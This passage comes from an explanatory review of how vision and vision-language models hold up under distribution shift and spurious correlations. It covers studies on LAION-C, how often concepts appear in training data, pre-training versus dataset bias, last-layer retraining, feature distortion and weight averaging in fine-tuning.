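| Mosaic | Replaces each tile with another picture of similar color | 58.0% | 48.8% | 45.2% → 80.6% |
| Vertical lines | Redraws it in short colored strokes | 55.3% | 53.6% | 51.2% → 93.6% |
| Glitched | Shifts strips sideways and separates the color channels | 78.7% | 70.8% | 69.8% → 96.8% |
| Luminance checkerboard | Makes the squares of a grid much lighter or darker | 63.4% | 97.2% | 88.2% → 97.8% |
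| Geometric shapes | Covers it with circles, squares and stars | 40.4% | 81.0% | 64.4% → 89.8% |
| Stickers | Covers it with small patches of other photographs | 35.7% | 53.4% | 24.6% → 67.4% |

Averaged over all six distortions, EVA-G scored 67.5%, the best people 55.2% and the average person 47.0%. An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 19.9%, although on undistorted ImageNet it was only about nine points behind EVA-G. The gains from extra training show that the distorted pictures still contain enough information to classify most of them.

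The models' overall lead comes from the last three rows. On mosaics, strokes and glitches, the best people and the best models were about equal. Participants also had not practiced on these distortions, because Li and colleagues used different ones in the warm-up. People might improve with a few hundred trials of feedback, much as the CLIP model did.

Models and people also tended to fail on different pictures. Li and colleagues measured this with *error consistency*,

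$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of pictures on which two observers are both right or both wrong, and $p_e$ is the share one would expect if their errors were independent. Suppose a person and a model each classify 60% of the pictures correctly. By chance alone they would agree on $0.6^2+0.4^2=52\%$. If they actually agree on 76%, $\kappa$ is 0.5. For the real models and people it stayed below about 0.45, no higher than earlier work had found for older and weaker models.

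Li and colleagues suspect that the models use the background. At the highest strength, stickers cover about 92% of the object, yet some models still name it correctly. A strip of sea, for example, suggests that the hidden object is a boat. This shortcut works here because the distortions leave objects against their usual backgrounds.

Two general-purpose chat models in the comparison, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored 54.1% and 50.2% respectively. When GPT-4o made mistakes on stickers, it typically described what was on the stickers and missed the picture underneath. Both models date from 2024 and their successors are much stronger, so these scores are a poor guide to current systems.

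### What counts as unseen?

One line of work finds that CLIP transfers poorly to a domain missing from its training data, and the other finds that large models match or beat people on distortions that were probably absent from the models' training data. Both results can be right, because one concerns a new domain and the other concerns new distortions, and we can be more certain that the domain was missing from training than that the distortions were.

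The scores of 67.5% on LAION-C and 17.8% on renditions are not directly comparable. LAION-C's distorted photographs still show patches of real fur and grass between the stickers, and the models in the table had trained on ImageNet photographs of the same classes, while a line drawing of a cat has no fur texture. LAION-C also has 16 broad classes, which are much easier to choose among than the hundreds of narrow classes in the renditions test.

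The evidence that models haven't already seen the test domain is weaker for LAION-C. Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed the domain from the training data and trained a matched model with it as a control, but Li and colleagues couldn't do this because they tested 58 finished models. They relied on the models' lower scores and on a statistical distance between sets of images, which was about 70 between LAION and LAION-C and about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C. This distance shows that typical LAION-C images are further from typical web images than ImageNet-C images are. It can't rule out rare similar examples in the training data, and photo mosaics and glitch art are both popular on the web. Mintun and colleagues found that a few such examples can be enough to improve a model's performance.

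The training method can also make up for what the dataset lacks. EVA-G was trained to predict hidden patches of images, and Li and colleagues suggest that this may have prepared it for partly covered images. Their results only partly support this idea. BEiT-v2, which was also trained with hidden patches, scored 43.8% on stickers, well ahead of the large CLIP model, but 11.8% on geometric shapes, not far above the 6% expected from guessing.

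The two studies can also be read as agreeing. Extra training on the LAION-C distortions raised the CLIP model's average accuracy from 57% to 88%, so before that training it had about 65% of the accuracy it could reach with exposure. The corresponding figure for renditions is 45%. These ratios are only roughly comparable, because Li and colleagues trained directly on the test distortions, whereas Mayilvahanan and colleagues used whatever renditions the web provided. But in both studies, models generalized substantially to the new kind of image, and training on such images improved accuracy a great deal further. The practical question before deploying a model is therefore whether its training data included images like those it will have to process. Knowing that it was trained on web data only partly answers that question.

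### Rare things

Even a familiar style doesn't help if the object is rare in the training data. To measure how much this matters, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, took 4,029 concepts, mostly objects and scenes, from 27 test datasets and counted how often each one occurs in five collections of captioned images. A picture counted only if the concept appeared in its caption and an image-tagging program also found it in the picture, because captions often don't match what a picture shows.

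They then compared these counts with the performance of ten CLIP models and 24 image generators. In each case performance rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the count:

$$\text{accuracy}\approx a+b\,\log(\text{number of training examples})$$

Each further gain in accuracy of the same size requires multiplying the amount of training data. If going from 100 pictures of a bird species to 1,000 raises accuracy by ten points, the next ten points require 10,000 pictures and the ten after that require 100,000. Udandarao and colleagues argue that "zero-shot" is a misleading name for the models' performance, because they do well mainly on concepts that appeared often in their training data.

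Common concepts might look easier only because a large training collection is more likely to contain near-copies of the test images. To check, researchers used a method from Mayilvahanan et al. (2023) to remove the 50 million images most similar to the test sets from a collection of 200 million, then trained a new model on the rest. The new model was much less accurate, but how often a concept appeared in the training data still predicted how well the model recognized it. The trend also held for a model trained entirely on synthetic images and captions.

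Another explanation, harder to exclude, is that rare concepts are often narrow ones, such as a particular aircraft variant, which would be difficult to tell apart even with plenty of examples. The CLIP paper avoids this problem by testing the same concepts after training on different data. Radford and colleagues trained the same network on two collections of equal size, one of Flickr photographs and the other a sample of their own web data. Average zero-shot accuracy was almost the same, at 29.6% and 30.0% respectively. But the network trained on Flickr, where birds and flowers are popular subjects, scored 48.6% on flower species against 21.7% for the other, and 19.9% against 4.5% on birds. On car models it scored 3.8% against 10.9%. Radford and colleagues had not counted the flowers and cars in each collection, so the link to frequency is their conjecture, though a natural one.

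Collecting more web data may not solve the problem. Udandarao and colleagues found that most concepts are rare in all five collections and that largely the same ones are rare in each, even though the collections came from different sources and were filtered differently. Accuracy dropped markedly on *Let It Wag!*, a test set they built from these rare concepts, even for models trained on billions of images.

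## Which failures does pre-training leave in place?

A pre-trained model may have seen cats and dogs in every kind of setting and still learn the wrong rule for telling them apart. Engineers usually fine-tune it on their own labeled data, and if 90% of the cats in those data are indoors, the setting predicts the label as well for a pre-trained model as for one trained from scratch. Cohen-Wang and colleagues propose as a rule of thumb that pre-training helps with inputs unlike any in the labeled data but doesn't correct biases in those data.

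One study compared 55 pre-trained models, all fine-tuned on ImageNet, with 78 models trained on ImageNet from scratch. Some of the pre-trained models had substantial effective robustness on ImageNet-Sketch. On ImageNet-V2, none had more than 1.80 points of effective robustness, although the largest had a billion parameters and had trained on two billion captioned images.

### What the starting weights can change

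To explain the difference, Cohen-Wang and colleagues analyze logistic regression, a linear classifier that answers $+1$ when $w^{\top}x$ is positive and $-1$ when it is negative. Training minimizes

$$L_{\text{ref}}(w)=\sum_{(x,y)}\log\big(1+e^{-y\,w^{\top}x}\big)$$

by gradient descent from starting weights $w_{\text{init}}$, which are either random or the result of pre-training. Their theorem has two conditions. The training inputs must lie in a subspace $W_{\text{ref}}$ with fewer dimensions than the full input space, which means that some features never vary in the training data. The loss must also have a minimum. This rules out data that a linear classifier can separate perfectly, because on such data larger weights always reduce the loss further.

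With a suitable step size, gradient descent then converges to

$$\hat w=w^{*}_{\text{ref}}+\mathrm{proj}_{W_{\text{ref}}^{\perp}}\,w_{\text{init}}$$

The first term depends only on the training data. The second is the part of the starting weights orthogonal to every training input. The proof uses the fact that each example's contribution to the gradient is a multiple of its input $x$. Every gradient step therefore stays within $W_{\text{ref}}$ and does not change the orthogonal part of the weights. Within $W_{\text{ref}}$ the loss is strictly convex, so it has a single minimum, which gradient descent reaches from any starting point.

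Suppose each input has two features. The first, $x_1$, is $+1$ or $-1$ and agrees with the label 90% of the time, while the second, $x_2$, is always 0 in training. Setting the derivative with respect to $w_1$ to zero gives $e^{w_1}=0.9/0.1$, so training brings $w_1$ to $\ln 9\approx 2.197$ from any starting weights. The gradient for $w_2$ is zero at every step, so $w_2$ keeps its starting value.

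If the correlation reverses, so that $x_1$ agrees with the label only 10% of the time, and $x_2$ is still 0, every model scores 10%, with or without pre-training. But if the new inputs have $x_2=3y$, accuracy depends on the starting weights. A model whose pre-training set $w_2=1$ computes $2.197x_1+3y$, which always has the same sign as $y$, so it gets every input right even if the correlation has reversed. A model with $w_2=0$ still predicts from $x_1$ alone, so it is right 90% of the time, or 10% if the correlation has reversed.

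Pre-training could also have produced $w_2=-1$, and that model would get every input wrong. Something similar can happen in real networks. In an experiment cited by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, Salman and colleagues pre-trained a network on ImageNet, which has a tennis-ball class, and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10, which doesn't. The network remained highly sensitive to tennis balls in a picture, while one trained only on CIFAR-10 did not react much to them.

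The theorem doesn't directly apply to deep networks. They often fit their training data perfectly, which breaks the second condition. In the example, if $x_1$ always agreed with the label, $w_1$ would grow without limit, and once it passed 3 it would outweigh the pre-trained $w_2=1$ wherever $x_1$ was misleading. Logistic regression also takes its features as given, but pre-training changes the features a deep network computes.

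### Testing the rule on ImageNet

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the rule on deep networks with four altered versions of ImageNet. Two create in-support shifts. In the first, every image has a color tint. The tint is specific to the class for half of the training images, and random for the other half and for all the test images. In the second, half of the classes supply 20% of the training examples but 80% of the test examples. The other two versions create out-of-support shifts. Their training images are unaltered, while the test images are tinted in one version and upside down in the other.

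Cohen-Wang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP and another pre-trained image model in several ways and compared them with a network of the same design trained from scratch. The pre-trained models had substantial effective robustness on the tinted and upside-down test images and almost none on the two in-support shifts. Varying the strength of the bias made little difference, except that pre-training helped somewhat when 90% of the training images had their class's tint. They suggest that randomly tinted images were then so rare that they were almost out-of-support, and that pre-trained models may generalize better from a few such examples.

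For natural shifts, they split each test set with their classifier, counting an image as in-support if it was at least a fifth as likely to occur in ImageNet as in the shifted data. On ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, effective robustness was much higher on the out-of-support part. Those images are harder, which leaves more room for improvement, but a large difference remained after they reweighted the images so that the two parts matched in difficulty. The in-support parts are small: 162 of 50,889 sketches and 588 of 30,000 renditions. On ImageNet-V2, effective robustness was low on both parts, perhaps because its images are harder to classify but not unfamiliar.

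Some of the 55 models were trained on web images that probably included many sketches, so domain contamination may explain some of the apparent extrapolation.

### Fixing the bias separately

If pre-training and methods for correcting bias repair different failures, a model should benefit from both. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tried this on satellite images, training on those from 2002 to 2012 and testing on those from 2016 and 2017. They measured accuracy in the region where the model did worst, so the test involved both later years and regions that were rare in training. To correct the regional bias, they used Deep Feature Reweighting, which retrains only a network's last layer on data that give every group equal weight.

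Pre-training and reweighting each gave some effective robustness, and combining them gave the most. The two methods corrected largely different images, and the combined model classified most of both sets correctly. These results are better evidence than the combined score alone that the methods repair separate failures, since two methods that repaired the same failure should have corrected mostly the same images.

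Another way to deal with bias is to fine-tune on a small dataset that doesn't have it. In CelebA, 24% of the women are blond but only 2% of the men. Cohen-Wang and colleagues took portraits of women and used an image editor to change blond hair to brown or black and other hair to blond. They kept both versions of each picture, so age, hairstyle and everything else occurred equally often with each hair color.

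Fine-tuning CLIP on the full CelebA dataset gave little effective robustness over models trained from scratch. Fine-tuning it on 64 images, a mix of originals and edited copies, gave high accuracy and high effective robustness. Networks trained from scratch on the edited data needed many more examples to reach comparable accuracy, and they generalized less well from women to men. CLIP had less to learn from the 64 images because it started as a zero-shot classifier for "blond" and "non-blond".

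*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (Fazla and Hashemi, 2026) also favors a small selection over the full data, but without using edited pictures or group labels. The method first trains one network to rely on whatever is easiest to learn, then a second to learn what the first missed. The two networks' losses indicate how hard the spurious and core parts of each picture are, and the method uses both losses to choose which pictures to keep. ERM on the selected 10% of Waterbirds improved worst-group accuracy by 11.33%.

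### How a few counterexamples help

Language models seem at first to contradict the rule of thumb. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020) studies the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Its training data is MNLI, a set of 393,000 sentence pairs in which a second sentence that repeats words from the first usually follows from it. The HANS test set contains pairs for which this shortcut fails. For example, "The judge left" uses only words from "The lawyer who advised the judge left" but doesn't follow from it.

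A BERT model trained on MNLI from scratch scored 49.9% on HANS, about the same as guessing. Pre-trained BERT scored 62.5%, and RoBERTa-large, which has more parameters and was pre-trained on ten times as much text, scored 77.1%. Pre-training seemed to have weakened the bias.

But MNLI contains 727 pairs of the kind found in HANS. To test whether the models had learned from these exceptions, Tu and colleagues removed pairs in which the second sentence didn't follow from the first, starting with those whose sentences shared the most words. After they removed 6.4% of the training data, most pre-trained models performed close to chance. Removing the same number of pairs at random did not have this effect. Pre-training had helped the models learn from rare exceptions, but it hardly helped when those exceptions were missing.

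The exceptions also have to be easy enough to learn from. A second test set, PAWS, contains pairs of questions with the same words in a different order, such as "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and "Are all dogs dumb or can some be smart?" The training data for that task included 247 such exceptions. On PAWS, BERT scored 40.6% without pre-training and 36.1% with it, and large RoBERTa scored 39.5%. When Tu and colleagues fine-tuned the models on almost 12,000 PAWS pairs, accuracy rose slowly to around 90%, while fine-tuning on the same number of HANS pairs quickly brought accuracy on HANS to 100%.

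Longer fine-tuning also helped. BERT's accuracy on ordinary MNLI pairs leveled off after about three passes through the data, but its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth, so using MNLI accuracy alone to decide when to stop would have ended training too early.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues see the HANS result as another case like the 90% tint, in which exceptions are so rare that the shift is nearly out-of-support. That is plausible, since 727 pairs are less than 0.2% of MNLI. But this explanation also makes the rule of thumb harder to refute, because one could explain any success on an in-support shift the same way. The rule would be more useful with an estimate of how rare the exceptions have to be.

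### Biases learned from the web

Using a model zero-shot avoids the biases of a fine-tuning dataset but not those of the pre-training data. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, looked for such biases with photographs of 45 kinds of animal from iNaturalist, a site where people share wildlife sightings. They labeled the background of each photograph and, for each animal, compared the backgrounds on which a small CLIP model did best and worst. The model recognized 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% of those on grass, and 87.8% of vultures against the sky but 41.8% of those in trees.

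They called the test set CounterAnimal, and other CLIP models lost accuracy on it too:

| CLIP model | Training data | Easy backgrounds | Hard backgrounds | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium (ViT-B/16) | OpenAI, 400 million pairs | 73.1% | 56.6% | 16.5 |
| Medium (ViT-B/16) | LAION, 2 billion | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 |
| Medium (ViT-B/16) | Filtered, 2 billion | 85.0% | 70.6% | 14.4 |
| Large (ViT-L/14) | OpenAI, 400 million pairs | 85.4% | 70.3% | 15.1 |
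| Large (ViT-L/14) | LAION, 2 billion | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 |
| Large (ViT-L/14) | Filtered, 2 billion | 90.8% | 80.6% | 10.2 |
| Very large (ViT-bigG/14) | LAION, 2 billion | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 |

Larger models and carefully filtered data reduced the drop, but more data alone did not. Wang and colleagues also found smaller drops for ordinary ImageNet classifiers, but the comparison favors those classifiers because the test uses the animals and backgrounds that gave a CLIP model trouble. They designed it this way to correct for earlier test sets built around the weaknesses of ImageNet models. With this design, the test can show that CLIP has its own biases, but not that it has more than ImageNet models do.

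The background may not explain the whole drop, since a vulture against the sky is usually flying, while one in a tree is perched and perhaps half hidden. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) masks parts of a picture to test which ones affect CLIP's answer, and attributes the errors on CounterAnimal to viewpoint, size and confusion between similar species. When *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) separated the object from its background, the drops for two large CLIP models stayed at about 10 and 6 points, so reliance on the background can't be the only cause. *From What to How* (2025) reports that CLIP withstands spurious correlations better than linear classifiers do, and that larger versions do better still, although ambiguous class names and text inside pictures often mislead it.

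A larger and more recent comparison, *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026), casts doubt on the benefit of size. It tested 194 CLIP-type models without fine-tuning. The rank correlation between parameter count and performance was 0.68 for ImageNet accuracy, 0.48 for worst-group accuracy on CelebA and 0.05 for worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars. Three models with ImageNet accuracies between 83% and 85% had worst-group accuracies on UrbanCars of 31.2%, 73.6% and 86.4%.

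Larger models often differ in other ways, so Sarridis and colleagues also compared models that differed only in size. On average, the larger model's accuracy was 2.6 points higher on ImageNet, but its worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars was 4.2 points lower. That average drop doesn't reliably predict the effect on any one model, because worst-group accuracy rose in 12 of the comparisons and fell in 13.

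The amount of training data still mattered on UrbanCars, with a correlation of 0.41. The two studies' results conflict on whether size or quantity of data helps, possibly because UrbanCars uses composite images with two misleading cues, while CounterAnimal uses real photographs. In both studies, better-selected data helped. Models trained on one curated collection of about two billion pairs averaged 78.7% on UrbanCars, compared with 54.1% for an unfiltered collection of similar size. Those averages mix architectures, but comparisons within the same architecture showed the same pattern.

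### Misleading questions for chat models

Chat models that accept images also make mistakes of this kind. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) built a test set of them, called SpuriVerse, from GPT-4o's wrong answers to 11,225 multiple-choice questions about pictures. GPT-4o and then human reviewers picked out the errors that a spurious feature seemed to have caused, such as answering that it is raining because someone in the sunshine holds an umbrella. For each of these errors, an image generator made ten pictures with the feature and ten without it. The final test set contains the 124 questions on which the feature lowered the accuracy of at least one of three strong models by 30 points or more.

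The best of 15 models scored 37.9% on the original pictures, below the 40.7% expected from guessing, which suggests that the misleading feature draws models towards a particular wrong answer. GPT-4o scored 15.3%, but this is low because of how Yang and colleagues chose the questions. The generated pictures are a fairer test. The best score on those with the misleading feature was 51.5%, while the same models scored between 64% and 85% on ordinary questions. All of the models date from 2025 or earlier, and current models are much stronger.

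Asking a model to reason step by step did little to improve accuracy on the original questions. Telling it to list possible spurious features and ignore them raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 16.1% to 41.9%. Fine-tuning had a much larger effect. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned two open models, a Qwen and a Llama, on some of the spurious correlations and tested them on others. The table gives accuracy on the original pictures for correlations left out of fine-tuning, and on ordinary questions.

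| Extra training on | Qwen, misleading | Qwen, ordinary | Llama, misleading | Llama, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.2% | 81.2% | 41.6% | 73.4% |
| Ordinary questions | 34.4% | 79.8% | 48.8% | 71.2% |
| Original misleading pictures | 45.6% | 81.4% | 59.2% | 66.5% |
| Generated misleading pictures | 78.4% | 67.2% | 80.0% | 56.8% |
| Generated and ordinary | 64.8% | 74.5% | 71.2% | 64.7% |

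Yang and colleagues conclude that the models learned a general skill of looking past shortcuts, but the models could instead have learned to avoid the most tempting answer, which is wrong in every misleading question. That would also explain the loss of 14 to 17 points on ordinary questions, where the tempting answer is usually right. Each test used only about 25 of the original misleading questions. Still, the large improvement shows that training on known spurious correlations can change how a model handles unfamiliar ones.

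Such training needs examples, and nobody has a full list of the associations a model has learned from the web. *SPELUNKA* (2026) describes finding these associations as an ongoing challenge and proposes a way to search for them without first specifying a task.

### When only the last layer is wrong

A network that gives the wrong answer may still have computed the features it needed for the right one. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a network on their own version of Waterbirds, with the usual 95% correlation between bird and background. Its worst-group accuracy was 73.8% on ordinary test pictures and 93.7% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain gray. With a training set in which every waterbird was over water and every landbird over land, worst-group accuracy was only 38.4% on ordinary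 pictures but 94% on gray. A network trained only on gray backgrounds reached 95.5%, so the other networks had learned to recognize the birds almost as well.

These networks had been pre-trained on ImageNet, which might have taught them the bird features, so Kirichenko and colleagues also trained small networks from scratch on pairs of stacked pictures. The top picture was a handwritten 0 or 1, and the bottom one was harder to classify, such as a coat or a dress. When the digit always matched the label in training, the networks used only the digit, and worst-group accuracy was zero. But a new linear classifier trained on the features in the last hidden layer could tell coats from dresses well. When cars and trucks replaced the clothes, the new classifier worked only if the digit sometimes didn't match the label in training. So a spurious feature can prevent a network from learning the core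 feature, but only when the spurious feature is perfectly reliable and much simpler.

Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) makes use of the features that ERM has already learned:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way.
2. Freeze everything except the last layer, which adds up the network's features with a weight for each.
3. Take held-out data with group labels and draw subsets that contain equally many examples of each group.
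4. Train a new last layer on each subset and average the results.

The example of the blurry cats and dogs shows why this works. There, the setting is right 90% of the time and the outline 85%. If the network computes each clue as $+1$ or $-1$, logistic regression gives the setting a weight of $\ln(0.90/0.10)\approx2.20$ and the outline a weight of $\ln(0.85/0.15)\approx1.73$, so the classifier follows the setting whenever the two conflict. In balanced data the setting is right only half the time, so its weight falls to $\ln(0.50/0.50)=0$. The outline's weight stays the same, and the classifier is 85% accurate in any setting.

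This qualifies the claim that pre-training is ineffective against bias. Cohen-Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the whole pre-trained network on biased data, which can distort the pre-trained features. The fine-tuned model still used the bias, but this doesn't show that it lacked the features to do otherwise. Pre-training may supply those features while the biased labels determine how much weight each one gets. That would explain why 64 edited portraits were enough, since the network mainly had to learn which of its features to use. Pre-training can't supply information about which features will remain reliable, whereas DFR gets this information from the group labels.

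Retraining the last layer is limited because a network can discard important information before that layer, as Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) point out in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*. They obtained significantly better worst-group accuracy on several standard datasets by training the new classifier on features selected from all the layers.

Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, found that rescaling the features can help even without group labels. A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on a network's features, like the new last layer in DFR. Many probes may fit the training data perfectly, and the usual methods favor the one with the smallest weights. A feature that varies a lot needs only a small weight to have a large effect, so these methods favor high-variance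 features.

Let $\lambda_k$ be the variance of the features along the $k$-th principal direction, and let $v_k$ be the weight the probe would give that direction if all of them had variance 1. The usual penalty on large weights is then proportional to

$$\sum_k \frac{v_k^2}{\lambda_k}$$

Relying on a direction with variance 25 therefore takes a squared weight one twenty-fifth as large as relying equally on one with variance 1. Whitening removes this advantage by rescaling the features so that every direction has the same variance and none are correlated. Whitening can help without new data because the probe has several possible solutions. The theorem of Cohen-Wang and colleagues excludes this case by requiring a loss with a minimum.

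On Waterbirds, whitening raised the worst-group accuracy of an ordinary probe by 13.5 points. It also helped significantly on CelebA, but not on MultiNLI, a version of the sentence-pair task in which the spurious feature is the presence of a negation. Adding whitening to DFR improved worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds but made no significant difference on the other two datasets. Holstege and colleagues acknowledge that the method relies on the assumption that spurious features are the ones with high variance. If the high-variance feature is the useful one, whitening makes the probe rely less on it.

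## How much pre-trained robustness survives fine-tuning?

Fine-tuning can also destroy a model's robustness. CLIP can classify pictures from text prompts alone, but engineers usually want higher accuracy on their own task. To get it, they can train a linear classifier on the frozen network's features (*linear probing*) or train every layer (*full fine-tuning*). In *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) compared prompting with these two methods on a large CLIP model. One of their test sets, ImageNet-A, contains photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified.

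| Adaptation | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-R | Sketch | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A | Average of the five shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text prompts only | 76.6% | 70.5% | 89.0% | 60.9% | 69.1% | 77.7% | 73.4% |
| Linear probing | 85.2% | 75.8% | 85.3% | 58.7% | 67.2% | 76.1% | 72.6% |
| Full fine-tuning | 86.2% | 76.8% | 79.8% | 57.9% | 63.3% | 65.4% | 68.6% |

Full fine-tuning gained almost ten points on ImageNet and lost almost five under shift.

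### Robustness over the course of fine-tuning

In *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (2021), Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues took networks pre-trained on Google's collection of 300 million images, fine-tuned them on ImageNet and measured their effective robustness after every pass through the fine-tuning data. Effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 peaked partway through fine-tuning and vanished by the end. Networks that started from random weights never had significant effective robustness. On ImageNet-R and ObjectNet, the pre-trained networks kept some of their effective robustness.

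During fine-tuning, accuracy kept rising on both the reference test set and the new photographs, but accuracy on the new photographs rose too slowly to stay above the trend line for ordinary models. The networks' predictions also became more like those of ordinary models. At its peak, the best network correctly classified 10% of the ImageNet pictures that every ordinary model in the comparison got wrong.

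Keeping a network accurate on its pre-training task during fine-tuning is not enough to preserve its effective robustness. When Andreassen and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet network on CIFAR-10, its ImageNet accuracy fell from 69% to 39%. Mixing ImageNet pictures into the fine-tuning data kept that accuracy at 63%, but the network retained no more effective robustness than it did without them.

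Other work has found similar losses. In *Robustness of Deep Learning for Accelerated MRI* (2023), a model trained on diverse scans got worse on every other dataset after fine-tuning on one new dataset. *Re-calibrated Contrastive Loss for Transformation-Aware Prompt Conditioning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) still reports a gradual loss when CLIP fine-tuning runs longer.

### Feature distortion

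Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, explain part of the loss with a two-layer linear network. The first layer computes features $Bx$ from an input $x$, and the last layer turns them into a prediction $v^{\top}Bx$. Pre-training has made $B$ good, but $v$ starts at zero or at random because the task is new. Let $X$ hold the training inputs and $Y$ the correct answers. The gradient of the squared error with respect to $B$ is

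$$2v\,(XB^{\top}v-Y)^{\top}X$$

If a direction $u$ is orthogonal to every training input ($Xu=0$), fine-tuning does not change the features along $u$. It does change features along directions present in the task data, and the last layer adapts to these changes, so it no longer fits the unchanged features. Kumar and colleagues call this *feature distortion*.

Suppose there are two inputs and a single feature, $b_1x_1+b_2x_2$, with $b_1=b_2=1$ after pre-training. The correct answer is $2x_1+2x_2$, but $x_2$ is always 0 in the task data. Linear probing changes only the output weight $v$, which reaches 2 and gives the correct answer for every input. Full fine-tuning from $v=0$ raises $v$ and $b_1$ together until $vb_1=2$. With very small steps, it ends at $v\approx1.25$ and $b_1\approx1.60$. Since $b_2$ is still 1, the network predicts 1.25 instead of 2 for an input with $x_1=0$ and $x_2=1$.

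Untouched weights cause errors here because the layer above them has changed, although such weights are the source of pre-training's benefit in the theorem of Cohen-Wang and colleagues.

The analysis assumes that the training inputs span only part of the input space, that shifted inputs extend outside that part, and that one set of features suffices for both. If the pre-trained features are perfect, linear probing has no error on shifted data, while full fine-tuning has some error throughout training, so stopping early cannot remove it. If the features are imperfect, full fine-tuning has lower error than linear probing on reference data because it can correct them.

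The theory suggests a remedy, which Kumar and colleagues call LP-FT: probe first, then fine-tune all layers starting from the probed last layer. In the example, fine-tuning would start at $v=2$, where the error is already zero, and would change nothing. They tested the three methods on deep networks, using six training datasets and ten shifted test sets:

| Method | Average reference accuracy | Average shifted accuracy |
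|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| LP-FT | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Linear probing beat full fine-tuning on eight of the ten shifts. The exceptions were ImageNet-V2 and a similar re-creation of CIFAR-10, both very close to the original data. Even when Kumar and colleagues used the shifted test data to choose the learning rate and stopping point, linear probing had higher average accuracy (67.1%) than full fine-tuning (61.3%).

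They also measured how far features moved. On one set of animal pictures, full fine-tuning moved them by an average of 0.0188 for reference images and 0.0167 for shifted ones. Features of reference images moved more, as predicted, but the difference was small, whereas in the linear model some features don't move at all. LP-FT moved both by less than a fifteenth as much.

Linear probing does better than full fine-tuning only when the pre-trained features are good and the shift is large. With a weaker pre-trained network, full fine-tuning reached 71% accuracy on shifted animal pictures, compared with 66% for linear probing. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) compared seven methods across six training domains. Full fine-tuning had the highest average accuracy under shift (73%) and linear probing the lowest (61%).

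Feature distortion cannot explain the whole loss of robustness. In the comparison by Wortsman and colleagues, linear probing left CLIP's features unchanged and raised ImageNet accuracy by 8.6 points, but accuracy under distribution shift fell slightly. The new last layer had presumably learned to rely on patterns that hold better in ImageNet than elsewhere.

### Averaging the old and new weights

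Wortsman and colleagues proposed a remedy that needs no extra training. Let $\theta_0$ be the weights of the zero-shot model and $\theta_1$ those after fine-tuning. Their method, WiSE-FT, uses the weighted average

$$\theta_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta_1$$

With full fine-tuning and $\alpha=0.5$, the large CLIP model reached 86.8% accuracy on ImageNet and averaged 76.9% on five shifted test sets. It beat both the zero-shot and the fully fine-tuned model on all six test sets.

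Averaging the weights of two networks normally produces an inaccurate network, because a network's output is not a linear function of its weights. It apparently works here because fine-tuning starts from $\theta_0$ and stays in a region where accuracy remains high along the straight line between $\theta_0$ and the fine-tuned weights. When only the last layer changes, averaging weights is the same as averaging outputs. In that case, Wortsman and colleagues found that the zero-shot model was more confident on most shifted data and the fine-tuned model was more confident on ImageNet, so the average tended to follow the more reliable model.

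Averaging also makes the result depend less on training settings. Without it, two learning rates with ImageNet accuracies within 0.3 points of each other differed by up to 8 points on shifted data, so an engineer can't tell which is better from ImageNet accuracy alone.

A more recent experiment suggests that much of the damage is reversible. In a single run reported in *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026), fine-tuning a large CLIP-type model on one collection of birds lowered its accuracy on a separate, held-out collection. Averaging the fine-tuned weights equally with the original ones ($\alpha=0.5$) raised the held-out accuracy from 71.6% to 82.3%, while accuracy on the birds used for fine-tuning stayed at about 91%. An even mixture isn't always best. For the object detectors in *Losing the name before the box* (2026), the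 preferred mixture was only about a quarter original weights.

### Fine-tuning with the original loss

Standard fine-tuning replaces CLIP's training objective with an ordinary classification loss. FLYP, the method introduced in *Finetune like you pretrain* (Goyal, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), keeps the contrastive loss. It turns each label into a sentence such as "a photo of a cat", treats that sentence as the image's caption, and continues training both the image and text networks.

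On a medium-sized CLIP model, full fine-tuning reached 81.4% accuracy on ImageNet and averaged 54.8% under distribution shift. LP-FT reached 81.8% and 60.5%, and FLYP reached 82.6% and 60.2%. Weight averaging raised the accuracies under shift to 61.3% for full fine-tuning, 61.8% for LP-FT and 63.2% for FLYP. Full fine-tuning started here from a last layer built from text prompts, so a random last layer can't be the only cause of its low accuracy under shift.

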